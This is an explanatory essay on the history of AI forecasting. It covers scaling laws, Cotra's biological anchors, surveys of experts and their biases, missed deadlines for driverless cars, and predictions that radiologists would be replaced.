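The losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only 1.3%, but on a test of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. The formula does not predict a gap of that size. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and its unprompted text was no less toxic.

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens matter little. A model that drafts invoices can lower its loss by predicting polite phrases better while still getting the total wrong as often as before. The customer cares about the total, which may be only two or three tokens long. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss leads to better performance on real tasks. They drew a comparison with the economy, whose smooth overall growth does not show which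 technologies are behind it.

The 20-to-1 rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a company that serves millions of customers also pays each time it runs the model. It can save money by training a smaller model for longer than the rule recommends. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 8B on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A scaling law for training loss does not directly measure running cost or reliability.

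With these formulas, forecasters could predict one result of using more compute, but to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, they still had to decide how much compute would be enough.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra tried to do this in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. She wanted to date *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her forecast was a chain of four estimates:

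1. **Compute required.** How many operations would it take to train such a system with the methods of 2020?
2. **Algorithmic progress.** How fast would better methods reduce that number?
3. **Price.** How fast would the cost of an operation fall?
4. **Spending.** How much would somebody pay for one training run?

The first two give the compute that the system needs, and the last two give the compute that a developer can afford in each year. Transformative AI becomes possible when the affordable compute reaches the amount needed.

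Nobody knew how much compute was required, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses from biology, which she called anchors. One was the computation a brain does while a person grows up. She estimated that the brain does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, ten times Moravec's figure. Over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that makes 10<sup>24</sup> operations, before any allowance for machines that learn less efficiently than children. At the other extreme was the computation done by all animal brains during evolution, more than 10<sup>40</sup> operations. She gave most of the weight to anchors in between, which combined the size of the brain with the length of the tasks a model would have to learn. She reserved 10% for the possibility that every anchor was too low.

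The result was an even chance of transformative AI by the early 2050s. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, criticized the whole approach in 2021. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He also expected someone to find a new kind of method, whose effect would not look like a steady fall in the compute required. Airplanes were impossible to build in 1900 but possible in 1920, a change that a smooth curve of improving methods would not have captured. If existing AI methods would take until the 2050s, he thought researchers would probably find better ones first.

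Most people who held the breakthrough view expected a long wait. Yudkowsky instead used the uncertainty about future insights to argue for an earlier date than Cotra's, though he did not commit to a year.

By 2026 it was possible to check some of the links. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post from February of that year, uses a comparison by John Crox, who took measured growth and recent projections from Epoch AI:

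| Growth per year | Cotra's forecast | Crox's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Gain from algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Both combined | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra's forecasts of price and spending were fairly close, though she made them before the boom in data centers. She did not account for companies letting training runs last longer, and her forecast of algorithmic progress was far too low.

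Cotra's main source for that number was a study of how the compute needed to match AlexNet fell over time. It halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She thought progress toward a much harder goal would be slower, so she lowered the figure. Later research found that progress was faster on hard tasks, because researchers had already made most of the easy improvements on simple ones. She wrote in the report that she had spent less time on this estimate than on the other three.

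The error matters because it compounds. Suppose the goal needs a trillion times as much effective compute as developers had in 2020. Reaching it would take 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. (Cotra's date was later than this calculation gives because she expected growth in spending to slow down.) As with Moravec's forecasts, the growth rate mattered more than the brain estimate, since a hundredfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by less than four years at the slower rate and about two at the faster one.

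In 2023, Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson published a version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up its own development. It gave a median of 2043. When Crox put the newer growth rates into it, the date moved to 2030.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra's method was good but her date was about twenty years too late. The conclusion about her date is premature, because the post judges it against what forecasters now expect, and many of them extrapolate from the same trends. Measurements have corrected her growth rates, but they have not confirmed how much compute the goal requires. They have at least made her lowest anchor, the 10<sup>24</sup> operations of a human upbringing, look doubtful. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as many operations, with better methods than those of 2020, and it did not match people across all intellectual work.

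Yudkowsky was probably right that Cotra's date was too late. He emphasized that a new method could make the old measurements irrelevant, but Astral Codex Ten finds that no method has done so since 2020. It counts the reasoning models of 2024 as a change in the existing trend rather than a break from it.

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had also pointed out that Cotra gave a wide range for the compute required but only single numbers for the growth rates. Her model therefore understated the uncertainty, and gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely.

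## 2005–2023: Forecasts are counted by group

Moravec, Kurzweil and Allen each gave their own views. Finding out whether futurists as a group expect AI earlier than practitioners do required collecting and comparing many forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a 2018 count of about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI.

The most widely used collection came from the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It paid two researchers to search for statements made since 1950. They found 257, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range.

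Armstrong and Sotala then compared 62 forecasts labeled "expert" with 33 labeled "non-expert" and saw no real difference. Of these, 21 expert forecasts (34%) and 13 non-expert forecasts (39%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. They concluded that expertise in AI did not improve forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive.

Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect this. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they do the same task repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, but someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades for an answer. Like people who hold the breakthrough view, Armstrong and Sotala also thought that forecasters could predict "grind", or hard work of a familiar kind, much better than insight.

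### The misread column

In 2016 Katja Grace reported in a post for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, that the comparison depended on a spreadsheet error. The data Armstrong and Sotala had published did not record who was an expert. One column marked forecasts that relied on "expert authority", which seems to have meant that the forecaster trusted an expert's intuition, his own or somebody else's, without giving further reasons. It marked 62 forecasts, the same as the number of supposed experts. Sotala thought this column must have been mistaken for a record of who was an expert, and he and Armstrong agreed that the finding was a mistake.

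Because of the mix-up, an AI researcher who explained his reasoning could count as a non-expert. The non-experts included the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, while the experts included Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the unreliable 1970 *Life* article. Kurzweil, Moravec, I. J. Good and Rodney Brooks appeared in both groups, because the collection included several forecasts by each. Grace found only about ten obviously doubtful labels among the 95, but she thought that was enough to make the result worthless as evidence about experts.

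### Four groups instead of two

AI Impacts had already sorted the forecasters by occupation. Its staff first removed duplicates, survey results and forecasts that the same person had repeated within ten years, and added a few missing ones, which left 65 forecasts. They separated AGI researchers, who work directly on general intelligence, from other AI researchers. The medians in this table come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, and the group sizes come from its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. The shares, which Armstrong calculated for Grace's post, include forecasts from before 2000.

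| Group | Forecasts since 2000 | Median date | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |
| All | 41 | 2042 | 36% | 22% |

Futurists predicted that human-level AI would arrive 20 years earlier than most AI researchers did, but only two years earlier than AGI researchers, who are also practitioners. Comparing experts with everyone else would not show this. Weighted by group size, about 37% of forecasts by the two kinds of researcher put human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead, against about 34% of those by futurists and others. Armstrong and Sotala might therefore have seen little difference between experts and non-experts even with the right labels, because each side includes both people who expect AI soon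 and people who don't.

The order was different in forecasts made before 2000. The median predicted date was 1988 for seven AI researchers and 2031 for eight futurists. Most of the researchers made their forecasts in the early years of the field, so even a wait of 25 or 30 years gave an early date. Their earlier median doesn't mean that they expected a shorter wait.

The medians since 2000 are also shaky. The futurist group has only six people, and a colleague of Grace's sorted people into groups quickly, using general knowledge and some online searching. In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (2015), Grace suspects that he was more likely to call someone a futurist if that person sounded confident about futuristic technology. If so, the sorting partly explains why the futurists' median is early.

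The dates also depend on how a reader interprets vague wording. If someone says AI will come "within 100 years", Armstrong's method gives a date 50 years away, and AI Impacts' method gives one 100 years away. For the same edited collection, the median of all forecasts was 2030 by Armstrong's method and 2037 by AI Impacts' method.

Muehlhauser found that the collection drew mostly on a few circles of people. The futurists of the 1990s had met on mailing lists about the singularity, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, was active on one of them. The interviews from 2011 and 2012 appeared mostly on a website MIRI had created. Muehlhauser thought that people with contacts in machine learning might have collected quite different forecasts.

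### Is AI always twenty years away?

The collection partly supports the common joke that AI has been twenty years away for as long as anyone has worked on it. More than a third of the forecasts put AI 16 to 25 years away, and forecasts made before and after 2000 predicted it about equally far ahead. But nearly two-thirds fall outside that range, and the similarity between forecasts is not very surprising, because most of the forecasters made their predictions within twenty years of one another.

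Armstrong and Sotala found it striking that 15 forecasts that had already failed showed the same pattern as the rest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a forecast could have failed by 2012 only if its date came before then, so the failures were bound to include few long-range forecasts. Armstrong's first write-up, *AI timeline predictions*, also points out that before the 1990s nobody in the collection predicted AI more than fifty years ahead. Many early skeptics gave no date because they said AI was impossible.

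Muehlhauser suggested a milder version of the joke. People who have no idea when a technology will arrive may guess 10 to 50 years, because less than 10 seems too soon when nobody knows how to build it, and more than 50 seems overconfident. He estimated by eye, from a chart of published forecasts and surveys, that the median predicted date had moved about a year later for every year that passed.

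A second popular claim is that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly called this the Maes-Garreau law. Pattie Maes of MIT had looked up people who predicted that they would one day copy their minds into computers, and found that each gave a date around their seventieth birthday. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* notes that, according to Kelly, nobody kept the data.

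Forecasts of human-level AI don't follow this pattern. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of the dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between forecasters' ages and how long they expected to wait. If everyone named the year of their own death, older people would give much shorter waits and the correlation would be close to −1. Maes may still have been right about the people she looked up, since copying a mind might save its owner's life and human-level AI would not do so directly.

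### Early surveys and the people who answered them

A survey can reach people who never publish a forecast, as Donald Michie's had in 1972. The difficulty is choosing whom to ask.

Two small polls of different groups gave very different forecasts. The organizers of a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, held for the field's fiftieth anniversary, asked when machines would first simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of those who voted, 41% said in more than 50 years and another 41% said never. Three years later, 21 people at a conference on AGI gave a median date of 2040 for AI to pass a Turing test and 2045 for it to do research worthy of a Nobel Prize. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report both results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, along with a larger survey of their own.

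In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when there would be a 50% chance of *high-level machine intelligence*, a term they introduced for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person:

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Attendees of two AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
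| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

The overall median of 2040 matches the AGI group's because that group was the largest and had the highest response rate. Without it, the median would have been between 2048 and 2050. Walsh (2017) objected in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that people who choose to work on general intelligence probably expect it early, and that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts in AI as a whole. But the median for those 29 was only ten years later than the AGI group's, so the choice of groups affected the result less than the Dartmouth poll might suggest.

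Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had similar doubts. In March 2016 he polled 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, researchers honored for a long record of important work. He wrote in MIT Technology Review (2016) that he had asked them when we would achieve *superintelligence*, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Etzioni presented the poll as refuting Nick Bostrom, who had used surveys of researchers in a 2014 book about the dangers of superintelligence.

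The two surveys hardly conflict, though. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, and a 75% chance that machines far better than people would follow within 30 years. Someone who agreed with them and expected superintelligence around 2055 would have told Etzioni "more than 25 years", which covered every date after 2041.

Allan Dafoe and the AI researcher Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not addressed the argument, independent of survey dates, that made Bostrom's book influential. Russell, one of the 80 fellows, was worried even though he had answered "more than 25 years".

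### Experts and newspaper readers

Walsh compared experts with members of the public. In early 2017 he put Müller and Bostrom's question about high-level machine intelligence to 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and 548 readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write about the news. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 for the AI experts, 2065 for the robotics experts and 2039 for the readers. For a 90% chance, both expert medians were after 2100 and the readers' was 2060.

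Walsh also asked which of 70 occupations machines were likely to take over in the next two decades. The AI experts picked 31 on average, and the readers picked between 36 and 37. People who picked more occupations also tended to give earlier dates for high-level machine intelligence.

The readers were not a cross-section of the public, since they reached the survey through an article about a program that had just beaten some of the world's best poker players. The article also discussed a well-known study in which a small group of economists and machine learning researchers had classified 37 of the same 70 occupations as at risk from automation. The readers' median was also 37. Readers who had just learned about a victory for AI may well have given earlier dates than they otherwise would have.

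Walsh's result is nevertheless hard to reconcile with AI Impacts' table, in which people outside AI and futurism gave the latest dates. That group was six people who had published an opinion about AI, while Walsh's non-experts were 548 people who had clicked on a link. The two groups have little in common, so the label "non-expert" is a poor guide to what they believe.

### Every task and every job

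AI Impacts and academic colleagues ran the largest surveys. They wrote to researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences, and about a fifth or fewer replied each time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first survey, from 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes those of 2022 and 2023.

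They asked about human-level AI in two ways. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) now meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom's. *Full automation of labor* (FAOL) meant that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. In both cases, respondents were to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it. The dates are for a 50% chance:

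| Survey | Respondents | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Logically, the two dates should be close together. A surgeon's occupation consists of tasks such as examining patients, making incisions and deciding when not to operate. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do the surgeon's too, which leaves little of the occupation for a human to do.

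Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the difference, but the questions did differ in other ways. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an existing job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case probably led them to give later dates. Only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People may also think of a task as short and well defined, and of an occupation as involving responsibility, judgment and physical work.

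This is a *framing effect*, a change in people's answers caused by how a question is asked. Another appeared within each question. The researchers asked half the respondents when the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half what the chance would be within certain numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Someone with a settled opinion would give equivalent answers either way. In 2023, respondents given the first version put an even chance of HLMI 17 years ahead, while those given the second put it 34 years ahead.

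To get a single date, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Some people gave chances only for about the next 50 years, so for them any date around 2116 comes from extending the curve far beyond the years they were asked about. This makes the FAOL dates especially uncertain.

Respondents in 2023 also estimated how far their own area of AI had come toward human level since they started working in it. If someone had seen 40% of the distance covered in ten years, the remaining 60% would take another 15 at the same pace. This calculation gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. The three questions were nearly the same, but the longest median wait was almost five times the shortest.

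The definition may have mattered less than its wording. Walsh's AI experts gave 2061 for machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person. A few months earlier, the 2016 respondents had given the same year for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than anyone, a much harder goal that should have a later date. The two samples were different, but many people seem to have been answering a vaguer question about when AI would be as good as humans.

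The 20-year difference between futurists and AI researchers is hard to interpret because the people in MIRI's collection did not all answer the same question, and wording alone can move a predicted date by 17 or 69 years.

The surveys' wording stayed almost the same, so their results can be compared over time. The predicted wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to about 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Most of the drop came in the 14 months before the 2023 survey, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers invited people from more conferences in 2023, but respondents from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as the rest.

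Expected dates for particular tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents gave earlier dates for 21 and later dates for 11. The average date became only one year earlier, compared with 13 years for HLMI and 48 for FAOL. Recent news seems to have changed forecasts more easily when the event was further away.

### Why the groups differ

Practitioners also disagree a great deal among themselves. In 2016, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had taken it in North America expected it in 74 years. This 44-year gap is more than twice the gap between futurists and AI researchers. Yet the two groups almost agreed on when machines could replace truck drivers, at 10.2 and 10.6 years. Neither seniority nor number of citations predicted a researcher's answer.

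Grace considered three reasons why AGI researchers expect AI sooner than their colleagues. They may know something others haven't learned yet. They may underestimate how long their own projects will take, as most people do. Or the field may attract people who already think AGI is close.

The last of these, a selection effect, can produce a large difference even if nobody is biased or badly informed. Suppose 100 AI researchers each expect human-level AI in a different year between 2020 and 2119. The 30 with the earliest dates go into AGI research because the goal looks reachable to them. Their median is about 2035, while the median of the other 70 is about 2085. A journalist who interviews only AGI researchers will conclude that experts expect human-level AI by 2035, although the median for all 100 is about 2070.

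Grace found it hard to believe that selection played no part. But she found that all three explanations would produce curves similar to those in the data, so the forecasts alone could not distinguish between them. If AGI researchers are better informed, their dates deserve extra weight, but if they are self-selected or too confident about their own work, the dates need correcting.

Public forecasts also depend on who chooses to speak. When AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people, the surveys gave later dates by roughly a decade, though the difference varied a lot and in one case went slightly the other way. Incentives may contribute, since a surprising date gets more attention than a dull one, and a date about 20 years away makes a researcher's work sound important with little risk of being proved wrong before retirement. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions*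 estimates that choosing forecasters from an optimistic field moves the median about two decades earlier, and that relying on voluntary statements moves it by less than a decade.

The 2016 and 2023 surveys were less prone to this problem. The invitations revealed little about the subject, the researchers paid people to take part, and in 2016 those who replied resembled those who didn't in seniority, citations and country of origin. In 2023 only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people, so enthusiasts are less likely to have dominated the results, but most respondents had not thought much about the question.

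*The Certainty Trough* (1998), by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, suggests another explanation, drawn from his work on nuclear missiles. People who produce knowledge about a technology, such as the engineers who design and test a guidance system, know its weak points and have some doubts. People who are committed to the program but don't do that work see mostly the finished results, and they are the most certain. People who oppose the program or prefer a rival technology doubt it most. MacKenzie therefore disputed the idea that people trust a technology more the closer they are to it. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the committed group sits in a dip, which gives the trough its name. One of the doubters was Barry Goldwater, who made missile accuracy an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign, according to *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science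 Abuse"* (2007), a reading group's blog post.

AI Impacts' medians fit this pattern fairly well. Most AI researchers, who deal with the failures of their own programs, gave 2051. Futurists, who are committed to the idea but don't build the systems, gave 2031, and outsiders gave 2101. AGI researchers fit less neatly because they do technical work and still gave 2033, so commitment seems to matter more than distance from the work. Walsh's readers don't fit at all, since they had no part in the work and no obvious commitment to it, yet expected AI more than twenty years sooner than the experts did. MacKenzie was also describing how sure people are that a technology works, which is different from how soon they expect it, since someone can be certain that human-level AI is a century away.

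## 2012–2026: Driverless cars and radiologists

Nobody can check the surveys' dates for human-level AI yet, but the dates given in some well-known forecasts about practical AI have already passed. Two of these forecasts were about driving cars and reading medical scans, jobs that seemed close to automation once neural networks began to recognize images well in 2012.

In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that you could "count on one hand" the years until ordinary people could experience driverless cars. Other companies soon gave dates. Three of the dates below appear in Keenable's online list, *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*.

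| Forecaster | Year | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | 2012 | driverless cars for ordinary people within five years | first public service in 2020, around Phoenix |
| Carlos Ghosn, Nissan | 2013 | self-driving cars by the end of the decade | missed |
| Mark Fields, Ford | 2016 | cars without pedals on the streets by 2021 | Argo AI, Ford's partner, closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | private car ownership all but over in major US cities by 2025 | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
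| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2016 | a Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | missed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2019 | more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | none in 2020 |

All of these people ran companies that hoped to profit from the technology. Some engineers were more careful. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said in March 2016 that the wait might be three years or thirty, because the cars would come first to places with good weather and easy roads. In January 2017 Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, said nobody in the industry was close to a car that could drive itself everywhere and in all conditions. He thought such a car, which still does not exist, would need far more miles of testing than anyone had logged.

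### Why a good demonstration says little about the date

Suppose a car must go a million miles between serious failures before a company can remove the driver, and it now goes 10,000. It has to become 100 times as reliable, which takes log<sub>2</sub>(100) = 6.6 doublings. Engineers would need about seven years if they could double the distance between failures every year, or about twenty if each doubling took three years.

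Someone watching a demonstration can't tell how far along the car is. If failures happen at random and the car averages *m* miles between them, its chance of completing a 20-mile drive without one is *e*<sup>−20/*m*</sup>:

| Miles between serious failures | Chance of a perfect 20-mile drive | Years to a million miles, doubling every year | Doubling every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 13 | 40 |
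| 1,000 | 98% | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 7 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 99.98% | 3 | 10 |

Even the worst of these cars usually gives a perfect demonstration, and a company that films several drives can publish the best one. A car's makers would have to drive about three million miles without a serious failure to be 95% confident that it averages at least a million miles between such failures.

Steady doubling may also be too much to expect, because engineers tend to fix the common problems first and the rarer ones take longer to find. A problem that occurs once in a million miles takes, on average, a million miles of driving to find.

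### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, whose driverless cars are now practical AI in the areas they serve. Waymo began 2026 with service in five US cities. Compton (2026) counted 14 by September 2 in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Later that month, Clubic reported 15 cities and more than 4,000 cars in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The company provides over 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

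It is less certain that the service is cheap to run. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found from state data that Waymo drove 47.9% of its California miles that summer without a passenger.

Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million driverless miles through June 2026, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo made this comparison itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, found a similar reduction. Its study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and finds 81% fewer injury crashes. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, the reduction was 68%. That reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, the rate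 was 4% higher than for people.

Some critics object that these studies compare new cars with expensive sensors to all the cars people drive, including old ones, so automatic emergency braking may explain much of the difference. This is a good reason to doubt that the software drives better than an attentive person in a new car, but it matters less to a passenger choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi. Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles for a separate comparison of fatal crashes.

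Tesla is much further behind. In October 2025 Musk said it would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. In June 2026 city officials counted about 50, compared with more than 250 for Waymo, according to Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026). Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reports that Tesla began public rides in Austin in September in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, and added Dallas on November 19. By mid-November Tesla had registered more driverless vehicles in Texas than Waymo, 1,507 to 1,321, although a registered car may not be carrying passengers.

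UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* puts Tesla's total at nearly two million miles without a human supervisor by the end of September. Waymo was driving that far about every four days that spring. Tesla now says customers' own cars may drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside its robotaxi zones.

Other companies gave up, including Uber, which sold its self-driving unit in 2020. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise was the first to run a regular service in downtown San Francisco. But in 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and Cruise was not fully open about it. GM suspended the service that year and shut it down in December 2024.

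### Brooks's predictions of January 2018

On January 1, 2018, Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. In the latest review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. He also reviews twenty forecasts about self-driving cars, all made by executives in 2017 or earlier. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he counts all eighteen as failures.

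Most of Brooks's own predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction can fail only if the event comes early. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" next to every item would have an excellent score so far and would have told readers very little. His dates are more informative when the event happened close to them:

| Prediction | No earlier than | What happened | Verdict |
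|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in Phoenix's suburbs in 2020 | borderline |
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities, using cars that people also drive | 2025 | Waymo passed ten cities in 2026, but with cars that serve only as taxis | right |
| The same in 50 of the 100 largest US cities | 2028 | Waymo had reached 15 by September 2026 | open |
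| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo offered nearly this in San Francisco by 2024 | about eight years too slow |
| A widely accepted "next big thing" in AI | 2023 | language models, in 2023 | right |

Brooks doesn't accept that his prediction about the San Francisco service was too slow. He points out that Waymo's cars call remote staff for help, reportedly every few miles, and that they don't stop for passengers everywhere a human driver would. But Hubbard's figures show 4.9 stops for remote help per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles, though they may leave out help given to moving cars. Remote help raises the cost of a ride, but passengers still travel without a driver in the car.

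Some of his other predictions were also too pessimistic. In January 2026 he wrote that a Tesla taxi without a steering wheel was "years away from any realistic deployment", and the public was riding in one eight months later. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars* (2024) quotes his warning that another AI winter might be "just around the corner", but the boom continued. Keenable also lists his 2018 prediction that by 2020, the year GPT-3 came out, the popular press would be reporting the end of the era of deep learning (many-layered neural networks).

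Brooks has been better at predicting how slowly a technology spreads than at predicting what it will be able to do. He was right that cities would not build special freeway lanes for driverless cars by 2021, and he expected driverless service to take years to spread from the first city to many. He picked the year the next big thing in AI would arrive, which he calls luck, but had no idea it would be language models.

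### Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. The ten-year deadline passed in 2026.

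Over those ten years, the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10%. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job postings, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. Hospitals also ignored the advice about training and offered a record 1,208 residency positions in 2025, according to Mousa in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

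Lohr (2025) reports in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* that the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital system based in Minnesota, increased its radiology staff by 55%, to more than 400. The staff grew much faster than the national rate, even though Mayo has invested heavily in AI. Its radiology department has a 40-person AI team, and one tool it developed instantly measures the volume of a kidney, saving a doctor 15 to 30 minutes per examination.

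By early 2026 American regulators had authorized about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Assodigitale's *L'IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026). Most look for one condition in one kind of image. Others draft reports or move urgent scans to the top of a doctor's list. About half of American radiologists use AI in some way.

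Hinton told Lohr by email in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and he now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together within a few years. Even the narrower claim was only partly right. In 2017 a program named CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, but such programs can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy on images from other hospitals. In 2026 Álvaro Palazón, a Spanish radiologist, said in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos* that AI was about as good as a typical radiologist on emergency chest and bone X-rays, but worse than a specialist in the area.

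### Rare cases

A single dark traffic light is a routine problem for a Waymo car, which can treat the intersection as a four-way stop but sometimes asks a person to confirm. Thousands of lights rarely go dark at once, but on December 20, 2025, a power outage darkened lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent more requests than the staff could answer promptly, so stopped cars blocked intersections. Waymo also stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 because of trouble around construction sites, and resumed at the end of July.

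Medical programs have similar trouble. One radiologist told Mousa that a program had mistaken surgical staples for bleeding. Developers often leave out blurry or ambiguous images when they train and test a program, so its scores come mostly from easy cases.

Pratt anticipated this problem when he called for much more testing. Brooks (2017) also warned against judging a machine's general competence by its performance on one task, the way people judge each other.

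### Liability and regulation

In the United States, Medicare pays for a radiology study only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes alone, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients. Driverless cars also face legal limits. California still requires a safety driver in every Tesla robotaxi in the San Francisco area.

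Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says they could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* disputes this. If Katz is right, a change in the law could let hospitals replace radiologists much sooner than the past decade suggests.

Regulators have some reason for caution. By 2010 doctors were using an older generation of detection software to help read about 74% of American mammograms. The software had done well in trials, but a study of 43 clinics found that those using it performed 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer.

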